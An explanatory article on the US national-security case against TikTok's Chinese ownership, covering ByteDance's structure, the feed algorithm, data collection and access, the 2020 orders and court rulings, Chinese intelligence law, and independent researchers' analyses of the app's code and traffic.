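# TikTok's Chinese ownership as a US national-security concern: the evidence on data access, backdoors and feed manipulation

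## ByteDance, TikTok's feed and what "access" can mean

TikTok is a social media app for making, sharing and watching short videos. In *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland, Attorney General* (2025), the US Supreme Court put its audience at more than 170 million people in the United States and more than one billion worldwide. Until January 2026, TikTok's sole owner was ByteDance, a company that two Chinese engineers founded in 2012 and that still did much of its work in China. From 2019, the US government treated that ownership as a national security risk. President Trump ordered a sale in 2020, officials then negotiated with the company over safeguards, and in April 2024 Congress passed a law that would bar the app unless ByteDance sold its US operations. A joint venture in which ByteDance keeps 19.9% took over the US app in January 2026.

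One fear behind these measures was that Beijing could obtain the detailed records TikTok gathers on its users. Chinese law obliges ByteDance to cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and US officials argued that Beijing could use this obligation to obtain the records in bulk. In an executive order of August 2020, Trump said China could use them to track the locations of federal employees and contractors, build files for blackmail, and spy on companies. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeated that list in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), when it upheld the law.

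The other fear was that whoever controls the software that picks each user's videos could secretly favour some views and suppress others in what Americans see. The government called this covert content manipulation, and its lawyers named Taiwan's relationship with China as a likely subject. The D.C. Circuit judges emphasised the word "covert". They wrote that after a sale, Americans could still watch as much Chinese propaganda as they liked, and the videos on the app might not change.

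Adam Presser, TikTok's head of operations, disputed both concerns in a sworn declaration of June 2024, part of the case record of the U.S. Supreme Court (2024). His declaration is one of the fuller public accounts of how the company worked, though TikTok was suing the government at the time.

### Who owned TikTok before 2026

ByteDance Ltd., a holding company registered in the Cayman Islands, stood at the top of the corporate structure. According to Presser, institutional investors such as General Atlantic and Susquehanna International Group owned about 58% of it and employees owned 21%. Zhang Yiming, a co-founder and Chinese national who lives in Singapore, owned the remaining 21%. The US government and ByteDance disagreed about how Chinese this made the company. The government described ByteDance as headquartered in China, while ByteDance acknowledged significant operations there.

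According to the D.C. Circuit, ByteDance Ltd. owned TikTok Ltd., which ran the app everywhere except China. TikTok Ltd. owned TikTok LLC, which owned TikTok Inc., the California company that provided the app to Americans. TikTok Inc. created a subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security Inc. (TTUSDS), to limit ByteDance's access to US users' data.

TikTok first reached the United States in May 2017, as part of a launch in more than 150 countries. That November ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a rival short-video app, and in August 2018 it moved Musical.ly's users to TikTok and relaunched the app in the US. The purchase later provided a legal basis for review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of agencies that examines foreign acquisitions for security risk.

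ByteDance does not offer TikTok in mainland China, where users have Douyin, a similar but separate app. On that side of the business, a Chinese state-owned enterprise acquired 1% of a subsidiary called Beijing Douyin Information Service. In a letter to nine US senators, TikTok (2022) said that the subsidiary needed this shareholder to obtain a Chinese news licence, and that the subsidiary neither owned nor controlled any TikTok company. The ownership chain the appeals judges described supports this, since it runs from the Cayman Islands to California without passing through the Beijing firm.

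The ties went beyond shares. In the same letter, TikTok confirmed that ByteDance had a part in hiring TikTok's key staff, and that TikTok's US employees used ByteDance software such as Lark, an internal system for messages and documents.

### How the feed chooses videos

TikTok opens on the For You feed, a continuous series of videos that differs for each user. The recommendation engine is the software that selects, scores and ranks those videos. Moderation comes before it, and other interventions can override it.

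Software first checks every new video against TikTok's rules, which forbid nudity, incitement to violence and hate speech, among other things. It removes some of the videos it flags and passes others to human moderators. Presser counted over 176 million removals in the last three months of 2023. Some videos, such as those showing adults drinking to excess, are allowed on the app but are ineligible for the feed.

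The engine draws a large pool of candidates for each user from the videos that pass. Machine-learning models then estimate how likely the user is to finish, like, share, comment on or skip each video. For example, TikTok says in its public guide to the system that if two people have engaged with the same two videos and one of them engages with a third, the other will probably like the third too. The engine combines the estimates into a single score for each video and sorts the pool from high to low.

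TikTok gives strong signals, such as a viewer finishing a longer video, more weight than weak ones, such as the viewer and creator living in the same country, according to a company post quoted in AdNews' *TikTok reveals details, and challenges, of its recommendation algorithm*. Suppose the models give a user a 60% chance of finishing a cooking video and a 5% chance of sharing it, against 20% and 1% for a football clip. The cooking video ranks higher whatever weight each action carries. If the user were more likely to share the football clip, the ranking would depend on the weights, and therefore on the people who set them.

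Before showing the top-ranked videos, the software replaces any that are too similar to those next to them, for instance because they use the same sound. It also applies other rules, such as one that ensures a share of the videos come from the user's own region.

Staff can also bypass the ranking. "Heating" means promoting a chosen video, and "filtering" means demoting or holding back videos, usually by rule. Presser gave Super Bowl highlights as an example of heating and extremely short clips as an example of filtering. He stated that a US-based reviewer checked every video promoted in the US, and that promotion affected less than 1% of US video views. His other figures imply roughly 9 trillion views by US users in 2023, so 1% would be about 90 billion. He gave no figure for filtering in the same passage.

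ByteDance engineers in China wrote the original code for the engine. Accounts differ slightly on who maintained it afterwards. The U.S. Supreme Court described the algorithm as "developed and maintained in China", whereas Presser said ByteDance employees in several countries, including China and the United States, continued to work on it. He added that TTUSDS and the American cloud company Oracle reviewed that code for the US app. Douyin and TikTok shared some basic components, though TikTok said its own app's algorithm and business logic were separate.

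### What the app collects

TikTok published what it may collect in its US privacy policy, which it revised several times. In TikTok's *Privacy Policy* (2020), the version of that December, the company listed the following, among other items:

- age, username, password, email address or phone number, and payment details where a payment required them
- videos, photographs and comments, and the content of private messages, with who took part and when each message was sent and read
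- names and phone numbers from the user's address book, with permission
- browsing and search history, including the videos watched
- the phone's model, carrier and IP address, the names of apps and files, and "keystroke patterns or rhythms"
- location worked out from the SIM card or IP address, and GPS data with permission

The company also reserved the right to infer a user's age, gender and interests from all this. 9to5Mac's *TikTok privacy policy now says app will collect faceprints and voiceprints* (2021) reported that the company added "faceprints and voiceprints" to the policy in June 2021. Presser pointed out, however, that TikTok did not require a real name, an employer or family relationships.

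A privacy policy can allow a company to collect more data than it actually does. TikTok's December 2020 policy, for example, allowed it to collect GPS data, but TikTok has stated elsewhere that the last version of the app able to do so dated from August 2020. TikTok (2023) repeated that current US versions collected no GPS data. In January 2026, however, a new US policy allowed the app to collect precise location data from users who agree, Fortune (2026) reported. EPIC, a privacy group, warned in *TikTok’s new privacy policy is sparking a backlash* (2026) that such data can reveal a home address or even the floor of an apartment building.

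TikTok's usual defence was that it collects no more data than the rest of the industry. Even if that is right, it doesn't answer the government's main objection, which was about who might obtain the data. In its 2020 privacy policy, TikTok told users that it might share their information with "a parent, subsidiary, or other affiliate of our corporate group", which included its parent, ByteDance.

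### Where data sits and who can read it

In October 2021 a TikTok executive, Michael Beckerman, testified to Congress that the company stored US user data in the United States. The following June its chief executive, Shou Chew, told senators in a letter that the company kept the data in Virginia, with a backup in Singapore, and also used rented cloud services. He wrote that "there is a distinction between data storage and data access" and that employees in China could have access to US user data, subject to security controls and to approval procedures that a US-based team oversaw.

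Both statements can be true because reading a record does not require moving it. For example, an engineer in Beijing might log in to an internal tool and request a user's file. The server in Virginia checks the engineer's account against a list of permissions and, if the account qualifies, sends a copy to Beijing. The original stays in Virginia, but the engineer can save or photograph the copy, and nobody in Virginia can take it back. The file's protection therefore depends on the list of permissions and the people who decide whose name goes on it. In a second letter to senators, TikTok (2023) wrote that it had historically granted access according to an employee's job and demonstrated need. Project Texas, its programme to move US data into Oracle's cloud, was also meant to tighten those permissions.

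Ordinary office work can also spread copies of user data. In the 2023 letter, TikTok described Lark as a collaboration tool and "not a database", but acknowledged that staff used such tools for tasks that sometimes required user data, such as helping people locked out of their accounts. A chat message containing a user's details is a second copy of them, stored wherever the chat system keeps its messages.

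The claim that "US user data" stays in the US also depends on which records count as user data. When Forbes reported that TikTok had kept financial information on American creators in China, the company replied that its testimony had concerned data collected in the app, which it considered separate from contracts and related documents from creators who earn money through TikTok.

The word "access" is also ambiguous. The security agreement that TikTok offered CFIUS in August 2022, which is in the U.S. Supreme Court record, defines it to include the "right or ability" to read or copy data, remotely or otherwise. By that definition, the engineer in Beijing has access as soon as he receives permission, even if he never opens a file.

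### Two meanings of "backdoor"

In computer security, a backdoor is a hidden way past a system's access controls, such as a secret password written into a program or code that quietly sends copies of files to an outside server. The nearest term in the proposed agreement is "Malicious Code", which includes code that "facilitates surveillance by unauthorized parties".

In the argument over TikTok, people often used "backdoor" loosely to mean any internal tool that reached user data by a route the controls did not cover, and sometimes any access from China at all. In a June 2022 press release, *Blackburn Leads Letter Demanding Answers On TikTok's Backdoor Data Access For Beijing*, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office applied the word to reports that the company's engineers in China had opened US data. An engineer who logs in with an approved account is not using a backdoor in the strict sense,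 even if users would object to the access.

Different evidence is relevant to each meaning of "access". Researchers may find hidden code by analyzing the app, but they cannot learn from it which ByteDance employees have accounts on the servers. Internal access records could show this, but would reveal little about hidden code.

### Four levels of claim

The claim that "China has TikTok's data" can mean at least four things, each requiring different proof. The table illustrates each meaning with the same invented case, involving an engineer in Beijing and an American who posts videos supporting Taiwan.

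| Claim | The invented case | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Access was possible | The engineer's account can open the American's location record. | Permission settings, system designs, a company's admission |
| Employees in China had access | The engineer opens the record. | Access logs, recordings, first-hand witnesses |
| Access was misused | The engineer uses the record to find the American's home and threaten her. | An internal investigation, messages, traces of the harm |
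| The Chinese state directed or received it | A security officer ordered the engineer to do it, or obtained the record from him. | Orders, intercepted communications, witnesses to the handover |

"Had access" in the second row means somebody looked at the data, which is narrower than the definition in the proposed agreement. The fourth claim does not depend on the third, because an engineer might open a record to make a legitimate repair and a security officer might then demand a copy.

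Proof of one claim does not establish the next, and a lack of proof for the fourth does not show that it is false, because an intelligence service would try to keep such a request secret. TikTok's firmest denial addressed this fourth claim. In the 2022 letter, Chew wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had never asked for US user data, and that the company had not provided any and would refuse if asked. He also wrote that employees in China could have access, which is compatible with that denial.

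The same scale applies to TikTok's feed. An engineer might be able to bury videos about Taiwan, might actually bury them, might do so to mislead viewers, and might do so on Beijing's orders.

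## The 2020 case against Chinese ownership

In October 2019, Senator Marco Rubio asked CFIUS to review ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly, which had closed almost two years earlier. Later that month Senators Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, asked the acting director of national intelligence to assess TikTok as a possible counterintelligence threat. They wrote that Chinese law compelled companies to help the Communist Party's intelligence work, and that they had no independent court to appeal to. TikTok replied that its data centres were all outside China and that Chinese law did not apply to its data.

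CFIUS sent ByteDance a questionnaire before the end of the year, according to the D.C. Circuit, and referred the matter to President Trump on 1 August 2020.

### The two August orders

Trump signed two orders in August 2020, under different laws. The first, issued on 6 August, relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Trump had declared one in May 2019 over foreign technology in general. The new order prohibited "any transaction" with ByteDance after 45 days and left Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to decide which transactions it covered.

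Trump said the Chinese Communist Party could use TikTok's data to track federal employees, blackmail people and conduct corporate espionage, but he did not explain how. The Commerce Department later described the general method, which is to combine large datasets to reveal a person's "pattern of life". For example, an analyst might look for accounts that connect from a military base on weekdays, see where those accounts connect at night, and then search their messages for evidence of an affair or a debt.

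The order's wording is mostly conditional. Trump wrote that TikTok's data collection "threatens to allow" the party access, that the app "reportedly censors" posts about Hong Kong and the Uyghurs, and that it "may also be used" for disinformation. He then wrote "These risks are real", and cited bans on government phones by the Department of Homeland Security and the armed forces, along with India's ban on TikTok and other Chinese apps. The American bans show that other officials were worried too. India's technology ministry had accused the apps of "stealing and surreptitiously transmitting" data to servers outside India, but the accusation covered a group of apps, not TikTok in particular, and a server outside India is not necessarily one that Beijing can read. The order therefore supports only the claim that access was possible.

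On 14 August, Trump used his power over foreign acquisitions to target TikTok's ownership, after his 6 August order had targeted its operation. The new order gave ByteDance until 12 November to give up its rights to US users' data and the assets that supported TikTok in the United States. It also allowed CFIUS officials to enter the companies' US premises to inspect and copy records.

### The Commerce Department's memo

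Ross published his list of prohibited transactions on 18 September. It covered keeping TikTok in an app store and providing it with internet hosting (Congressional Research Service, 2023). After a short postponement, the ban on downloads and updates was due to start on 27 September. The bans on hosting and other technical services, which would have shut the app down, were due to start on 12 November.

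Commerce officials had given their reasons in a 25-page memo the day before Ross published the list. Judge Carl Nichols summarised it in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020) of 7 December. According to the memo, China was building huge databases of Americans' personal information to help choose espionage targets, and could use images and voice recordings to train recognition software. The officials also found that TikTok kept a backup of all its US data in Singapore with Alibaba, another Chinese company. If so, Beijing had a possible route to the data that bypassed ByteDance.

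Much of the memo was about ByteDance's closeness to the Chinese state:

- In April 2018 the authorities forced ByteDance to close one of its other apps. Zhang Yiming publicly apologised and promised to give official party media more prominence.
- That June, employees raised their fists before a party flag and repeated an oath, according to the account of the memo in KPBS (2020).
- In April 2019 ByteDance signed a cooperation agreement with the publicity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police.
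- More than 500 government agencies, party organisations and official media outlets had accounts on Douyin, and people had watched government videos there over 1.6 billion times by June 2018.

These facts are specific, but they mostly concern ByteDance's business inside China. The police agreement, for instance, covered producing and spreading public-security publicity. An English version names "Toutiao and Tiktok", but the second name probably means Douyin, since TikTok does not operate in China. The officials relied on press reports for evidence of censorship on TikTok itself. Those reports said ByteDance had restricted posts abroad on subjects the party considered sensitive.

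ByteDance's record in China is good evidence of how it would respond to an order from Beijing, but much weaker evidence that Beijing had given it one about Americans. The officials nevertheless concluded that TikTok posed an "immitigable risk" unless ByteDance gave it up completely. The Washington Times (2020) quoted them describing ByteDance as a "reliable, useful and far reaching ear and mouthpiece for the Party".

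### The reply from TikTok's security chief

Roland Cloutier, who became TikTok's global chief security officer in April 2020, gave the company's answer in two court filings. His sworn statement, *Declaration of Roland Cloutier* (Cloutier, 2020), dates from 19 September, before the memo became public. He said that TikTok stored US user data in the United States and Singapore and none in China. The software split each user's data into fragments and spread them over many servers, so someone who broke into a data centre could not reassemble a record. This would also partly answer the concern about Alibaba, which Cloutier did not mention.

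TikTok also encrypted some types of data, and a security team in the United States managed the keys. Cloutier acknowledged that TikTok relied on ByteDance staff in China for some engineering work that required this data. Those staff could read it "in decrypted form" if they showed a need and the US team gave permission. He swore that the Chinese government had never requested TikTok user data, that any such request would need his office's approval, and that he would refuse it.

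His list of encrypted data included names, phone numbers, passwords, contact lists and direct messages, but not location, IP addresses or viewing history. He wrote that TikTok was "in the midst of a project" to extend its permission system to the types of data not on the list. This implies that the system did not yet cover them, including location, the data most relevant to the first harm in Trump's order. Cloutier's independence was also limited, because his job included security support for ByteDance as well as TikTok.

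The Commerce officials had written in their memo that storage, internal management and algorithms were "still partially shared across other ByteDance products", in a passage that Freezenet's *TikTok Correcting the Record* reproduces from The Verge. On 14 October, Cloutier called this inaccurate. Caixin's *TikTok Executive Rebuts U.S. Accusations That App Shares Info* (2020) reported that he said TikTok shared no infrastructure with ByteDance and no user data with Douyin, though several ByteDance products used some of the same underlying technology.

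According to a review in Lawfare, the journalist Emily Baker-White later argued in a book on the company that its leaders lied publicly about how much access staff in China kept. Cloutier's declaration is not fully consistent with that charge, since he told a federal court about the access in 2020. But he gave no figures for how many people in China had permission or how often they used it.

### The argument from Chinese law

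TikTok's controls would offer little protection if Beijing could order ByteDance to override them. Government lawyers argued that it could in the Department of Justice's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020). Their argument has four premises:

1. Chinese law obliges companies and citizens to help the state's intelligence and security agencies.
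2. ByteDance is subject to that law, because it has its headquarters in Beijing.
3. ByteDance can obtain US users' data from TikTok.
4. ByteDance could not refuse a demand, because China has no independent courts to protect it.

If all four are true, Beijing can obtain Americans' data through ByteDance whenever it chooses.

Three statutes support the first premise:

- **National Security Law (2015).** Article 77 requires citizens and organisations to give the security agencies, the police and the military "necessary support and assistance".
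- **National Intelligence Law (2017).** Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for that help.
- **Cybersecurity Law (2017).** Article 28 requires network operators to give technical support to the police and security agencies when these protect national security or investigate crimes.

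Specialists disagree about how much Article 7 adds. Murray Scot Tanner, an analyst of Chinese security policy, argued in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) that it created positive duties to help with intelligence work, where earlier laws had been mainly defensive. Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center argued in a 2024 essay that Americans had read more into this article than its text supports. Article 8, for example, requires intelligence work to follow the law and respect the rights of individuals and organisations. The Commerce officials also wrote that agencies could "take control of" an organisation's facilities and communications equipment. Article 17 is narrower than that phrase suggests, since it lets officers use or requisition vehicles, communications tools and buildings.

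The government also argued that the party could influence ByteDance through a party committee inside the company. The Department of Justice quoted the memo's description of such committees as a "source of political pressure across the boardroom". Reports of the committee's size differ. Nichols wrote that, by the government's account, over 130 committee members held management positions at the company, whereas KPBS described 130 party members working at the Beijing office. In later litigation the government gave a figure of at least 138 employees as of 2022. Roughly one in fifteen Chinese people belongs to the party, so a company with tens of thousands of staff would normally employ far more than 138 party members, and the figure makes more sense as a count of people with a role in the committee.

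Party committees are common in large Chinese companies, and Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate party organisations, so ByteDance's committee does little to set it apart from them. The committee does show that the party had a channel to managers that required no formal legal order. None of the public filings describes the committee giving an instruction about TikTok's American users.

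### Whether the law reaches data held abroad

TikTok argued that Chinese law did not apply to data in Virginia and Singapore. Article 2 of the Cybersecurity Law gives this argument some support, because it confines that law to networks within mainland China. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun had made a similar case for Huawei, the telecoms company, in 2018, advising that the intelligence law did not extend to a Chinese company's subsidiaries abroad.

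The Commerce officials replied that the subsidiaries' location made no difference, because Beijing could compel the parent. Similarly, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a US provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" even if the data is stored in another country, although the provider can challenge the demand in court.

Even if Chinese law does not bind a company in California, as TikTok argues, Beijing could order an engineer or manager in China who could already open the data to hand it over. Cloutier's declaration shows that such people existed, though they needed permission from the US team. If nobody in China had a working account, ByteDance would have to tell staff in the United States to send the data, and they could refuse or alert the authorities. The third premise therefore depends on how TikTok set its permissions, which cannot be determined from the statutes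 or the memo.

TikTok's lawyer John Hall pointed out that many American technology companies also had substantial engineering staff in China, and that some had data-sharing agreements with Chinese firms, KPBS reported. This is a fair objection to any argument based only on having engineers in China, since Article 7 applies to them whoever employs them. However, an American parent company can cut off its Chinese office without anyone's permission, while a subsidiary like TikTok would need its parent's approval to cut off staff in China.

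### Whether ByteDance could refuse

Cloutier promised that TikTok would refuse a request from the Chinese government, but his promise covered only requests that came to his office in the United States. A security officer in Beijing would be more likely to approach ByteDance employees there. Under Article 28 of the intelligence law, a person who obstructs intelligence work can face up to 15 days' detention or criminal charges. Article 7 also imposes secrecy, so those employees might not be free to tell Cloutier about it. His statement that no request had ever arrived is therefore good evidence about his own office, but much weaker evidence about whether employees in Beijing had been approached.

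In *The Zhong Lun Declaration on the Obligations of Huawei and Other Chinese Companies under Chinese Law* (2019), Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, argued that Zhong Lun had treated the statutes as real limits on the Chinese state, when in practice a company had no reliable way to enforce them. Daum likewise thought that the wording of the intelligence law mattered little to the real risk. On this view, the fourth premise is the strongest and would hold even if China repealed Article 7. ByteDance's behaviour in 2018, when it closed an app and its founder apologised, is consistent with that premise.

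### Whether a power to compel shows that Beijing used it

This kind of argument can show only that access was possible. A state may have a power for years without using it against a particular company, and no public filing from 2020 describes a Chinese demand for TikTok's American data.

The CIA reportedly came to a similar view that summer. David Sanger and Julian Barnes reported in The New York Times that the White House had asked the agency whether TikTok was a security problem and had received a "highly equivocal" answer (quoted in Gruber, 2020). The analysts thought that Chinese intelligence could possibly intercept data or use the app to break into phones, but they had no evidence that it had done either. Business Insider's *CIA analysts reportedly told the White House there's 'no evidence' the Chinese* (2020) noted that Trump went ahead with the order of 6 August anyway.

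The CIA's assessment is not public, so it is unclear how confident the agency was or how much effort it put in. It might have missed a quiet request inside a Beijing office. But it had a reason to look and better sources than the Commerce officials, who relied heavily on press reports.

Others doubted that ownership was the right concern. The security expert Bruce Schneier told The Intercept (2024) that Russia did not have to own Facebook to use it in 2016, because it "just bought ads like everybody else". A foreign state can therefore spread propaganda without owning a platform. But Facebook could examine and remove those advertisements, whereas an owner that cooperated with the state would have no reason to look for them.

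### Why two courts blocked the ban

The ban never took effect because IEEPA does not let a president regulate, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import and export of "informational materials" such as films, photographs and news feeds. Congress added the exception for informational materials in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries.

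A group of TikTok creators sued in Pennsylvania, where Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked all the prohibitions on 30 October. She found that the ban indirectly regulated informational materials, even though its text mentioned only dealings between businesses, because it would stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with over 600 million users abroad. The Department of Commerce then gave notice that it would comply.

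Nichols, who heard the companies' own case in Washington, blocked the ban on downloads on 27 September and the remaining restrictions on 7 December. In the December opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020), he examined the ban's purpose. The memo gave two aims, to stop data from reaching China and to stop propaganda from reaching Americans. It defined the data to include "text, images, video, and audio", which is also what people post on TikTok. By warning about users' videos, the officials therefore helped show that they were trying to regulate informational materials.

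Nichols compared the case to closing The New York Times. The government might lawfully shut the newspaper for smuggling drugs, but under IEEPA it could not shut it to stop it from publishing news, even indirectly by barring paper suppliers from dealing with it.

Government lawyers replied that every TikTok post had value, at least to TikTok. Nichols answered that phone companies and postal services also gain from the messages they carry, so the government's reading would nearly eliminate the exception for personal communications. The lawyers also warned that under TikTok's reading, a president could not stop an enemy from setting up its own postal system in the United States. Nichols saw "something to this argument" but found no support for it in the text.

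In December Nichols added a second ground, that Ross had probably acted arbitrarily by ignoring an obvious alternative. According to the memo, only divestiture would remove the risk, and Trump had already ordered it. The Department of Commerce (2020) had announced that it might lift the prohibitions if the concerns were resolved by 12 November. But government lawyers conceded at the hearing that the ban would have taken effect even if ByteDance had divested. TikTok had also proposed that Oracle host all its US data, but Nichols was unsure that this would fully resolve the government's concerns.

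Both judges decided that the ban probably exceeded the president's powers under IEEPA, which was enough for a preliminary injunction. Neither found that there was no threat. In the September *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), Nichols wrote that there was "ample evidence" of a significant threat from China, but that the specific evidence about TikTok and ByteDance was "less substantial". He had read a sealed version of the memo as well as the public one, so his doubt did not come only from the redactions. The exceptions in IEEPA did not prevent Congress from passing its own law, as it did in 2024.

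### The alleged motives and the withdrawal of the ban

Critics suspected that Trump had other reasons. In July 2020 he had called a TikTok ban one possible way to punish China over the coronavirus. On 3 August he said that the US Treasury should receive a "substantial amount of money" from any sale. In its first complaint, TikTok (2020) argued that this demand would take its property without compensation and called the ban an election-year ploy against China. In a second complaint, TikTok said it was "revealing" that the ban took no account of the CFIUS review still under way.

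The Department of Justice denied that the security reasons were a pretext, and neither judge ruled on the question. The demand for money is hard to explain on security grounds, since a payment to the Treasury would not protect anyone's data. But senators from both parties had raised the issue in 2019, and CFIUS had begun its inquiry that year. Trump later played down the danger, asking a television interviewer in January 2025 whether it was really so important for China to spy on "young kids watching crazy videos".

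President Biden withdrew the 6 August order in June 2021, and the parties ended the Washington case the next month, before an appeals court had ruled. His replacement order kept the main concern. According to the D.C. Circuit, Biden wrote that China's access to large stores of Americans' data "presents a significant risk" and asked agencies to propose measures for all apps with links to foreign adversaries.

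CFIUS twice extended the deadline in the divestiture order of 14 August 2020, and the last extension expired on 4 December without a sale. Biden left the order in place. ByteDance's challenge to it went on hold in February 2021 while the two sides negotiated. According to the House Republican Policy Committee, the order's prohibitions would end only once CFIUS had approved agreements with TikTok's new investors, under an executive order that Trump signed in September 2025.

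## Outside tests of the app's code and traffic

While US officials argued from Chinese law, independent researchers tested the app itself. No one needs ByteDance's permission to download TikTok, reverse-engineer its code and record the data it sends from a phone. The results are mainly evidence about whether the app contained a backdoor in the strict sense.

### How researchers examine an app

An Android app reaches the phone as compiled code. In static analysis, researchers use a decompiler to convert this code back into something close to what the programmers wrote, then search it for functions such as those that read contacts or record sound. ByteDance makes this harder by replacing most names in TikTok's code with single letters. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) adds that static analysis may miss code that an app downloads after installation.

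Dynamic analysis means running the app and watching what it does. Researchers usually route the phone's traffic through a computer that records it. Because the app encrypts its traffic, this computer has to pose as TikTok's server, decrypt each message and pass it on to the real one. TikTok guards against this with certificate pinning, which makes the app accept only servers whose digital certificates it already trusts. Researchers can alter the phone's software to defeat this check, and *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), a study of TikTok's feed, did so on simulated Android phones. Researchers can then read the messages and look up who owns each receiving address. *mopri* (2026), which presents a framework for testing apps, describes this lookup.

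Intercepting an app's traffic can miss some of the data it sends or receives. *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (2025) reports that decrypted traffic from TikTok's version for under-13s contained neither the web addresses nor the ID numbers of the videos on the screen, although the phone had obviously received the videos.

Researchers also check permissions. An Android app must declare which sensitive functions it may use, such as the camera or location, and the phone asks the user to approve the most sensitive ones. But apps can read some data without permission. In 2020 this included the iPhone's clipboard, which holds whatever the user last copied, sometimes a password.

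### Clipboard reading

In March 2020 Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk connected iPhones to Xcode, Apple's developer software, and searched the phones' system logs for clipboard events. Mysk's *Popular iPhone and iPad Apps Snooping on the Pasteboard* (2020) lists dozens of apps that read copied text every time they opened. TikTok was among them, as were The New York Times, Fox News and the messaging app Viber. The researchers could not tell what the apps did with the text.

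That June, Apple's test version of iOS 14 began alerting users whenever an app read the clipboard. One user, Jeremy Burge, found that TikTok read it "every 1-3 keystrokes", according to Engadget's *iOS 14's copy and paste detection forces TikTok to remove anti-spam feature*.

TikTok gave a different cause for each episode. In *Updates on our security roadmap*, its security chief, Cloutier (2020), blamed the March finding on Google advertising code, which TikTok had blocked from reading the clipboard on 16 April. He attributed the June alerts to an anti-spam feature added to the iPhone app on 22 May. The feature compared what users typed with what they had copied, to catch people pasting the same comment under hundreds of videos. Cloutier said it never sent data off the phone. TikTok removed it in version 16.6.1, released on 27 June. In *Protecting privacy on TikTok*, Kim (2020) reported in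 July that a further review had found code from Facebook and others trying to read the clipboard, and that TikTok had blocked it.

The anti-spam explanation fits the pattern Burge saw, since the feature had to check the clipboard as people typed. But neither the system log nor the alert records what an app does after a read, so neither can be used to confirm that the text stayed on the phone. The practice was also common. AppleInsider reported in June that 54 of 56 apps from the March research were still reading the clipboard. TikTok differed mainly in adding a new clipboard reader five weeks after blocking the old one.

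### Device identifiers

TikTok's collection of hardware addresses was more unusual. The Wall Street Journal tested nine Android versions of the app released between April 2018 and January 2020. It reported in August 2020 (also published by Fox Business as *TikTok tracked user data using tactic banned by Google*) that TikTok had collected each phone's MAC address for at least 15 months. A MAC address is a 12-digit number that identifies a device on a network, and the owner cannot reset it. Google had closed off these addresses to Android apps in 2015, but TikTok used a known loophole to collect them until an update on 18 November 2019.

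When a user first opened the app, it sent ByteDance the phone's MAC address and advertising ID together, before the user had accepted any terms. Android lets people reset the advertising ID so that advertisers lose track of them. But if a user deleted TikTok, reset the ID, reinstalled the app and signed up again under a new name, ByteDance would receive the new ID with the old MAC address and could connect the two accounts. Google's rules forbid this without the user's explicit consent.

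In 2018 AppCensus, a firm that analyses apps, had examined 25,152 popular Android apps and found only 347 of them, or 1.4%, sending MAC addresses through the loophole. Apart from the MAC addresses, the Journal found that TikTok did not collect an unusual amount of data for a mobile app. TikTok replied that "the current version" did not collect MAC addresses, which was consistent with the Journal's tests and did not dispute the finding about earlier versions.

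The Journal also found that TikTok wrapped most of the user data it sent in a second, custom layer of encryption. Marc Rogers of the security company Okta guessed that TikTok did this to stop Apple and Google from noticing the identifiers.

### Citizen Lab's comparison with Douyin

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, read what was under that layer. Its March 2021 report, *TikTok vs Douyin* (Lin, 2021), compared version 14.7.5 of TikTok for Android with version 9.6.0 of Douyin, ByteDance's app for China. Lin wiped each app's stored data, opened the app, refused every permission request and scrolled through a few videos while recording the traffic. Lin then searched the decompiled code for the names of the data fields in the recorded traffic to find out how the app had produced them.

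Lin got past the extra encryption by capturing the data as the app passed it to the encrypting module. The data consisted of details such as the phone's language, time zone and screen size, along with performance records. Lin saw no clear reason to encrypt these twice, since they were not confidential. The field for the MAC address contained only a dummy value, which fits the Journal's finding that TikTok had stopped collecting the address. Douyin was still sending the real one. This does not show whether Rogers's guess was right, because it was about earlier versions.

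TikTok did not appear to upload contacts, photographs or files. The US version did not declare the location permission, though the East and Southeast Asian version did. TikTok has said that some US versions up to August 2020 could collect GPS data, so the finding on location may not hold for every release, or for the iPhone app, which Lin did not test.

Lin concluded that TikTok's data collection was within industry norms. The app also sent Facebook information about most of the videos a user watched. In an accompanying explainer, Citizen Lab (2021) judged that TikTok and Facebook collected similar amounts of data, but called the industry's privacy standards "not a high bar". Ranking Digital Rights (2021), which compares companies' policies and did not test the app, found TikTok largely in line with Instagram and YouTube.

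**Traffic to China.** The explainer stated that TikTok "did not contact any servers within China" during the tests. This is limited evidence about where the data went, because all of TikTok's own server names led to Akamai, an American company that relays traffic through machines near the user. Lin's phone was in Canada, so it connected to machines in North America, and Lin could not find out where TikTok's own servers were. Citizen Lab acknowledged that servers outside China might later pass the data to servers inside it.

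**Dormant code.** TikTok and Douyin shared much of their code, and TikTok still contained pieces written for Douyin. Some settings came from the server, such as a value sent at login that seemed to control whether the user could share videos to Facebook. Lin worried that ByteDance could use such a value to switch on a dormant Douyin feature, by accident or on purpose. In the small part of the code that Lin examined, however, no harmful feature could be activated this way. One Douyin setting, for instance, remained in TikTok as a label, but ByteDance had removed the code that acted on it.

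The most worrying feature in Douyin was its ability to download and run new code without the user's involvement, because ByteDance could use it to change the app's behavior after anyone had inspected it. Lin found no sign of this feature in TikTok and thought it very unlikely that TikTok had it, though obfuscation could have hidden the relevant command.

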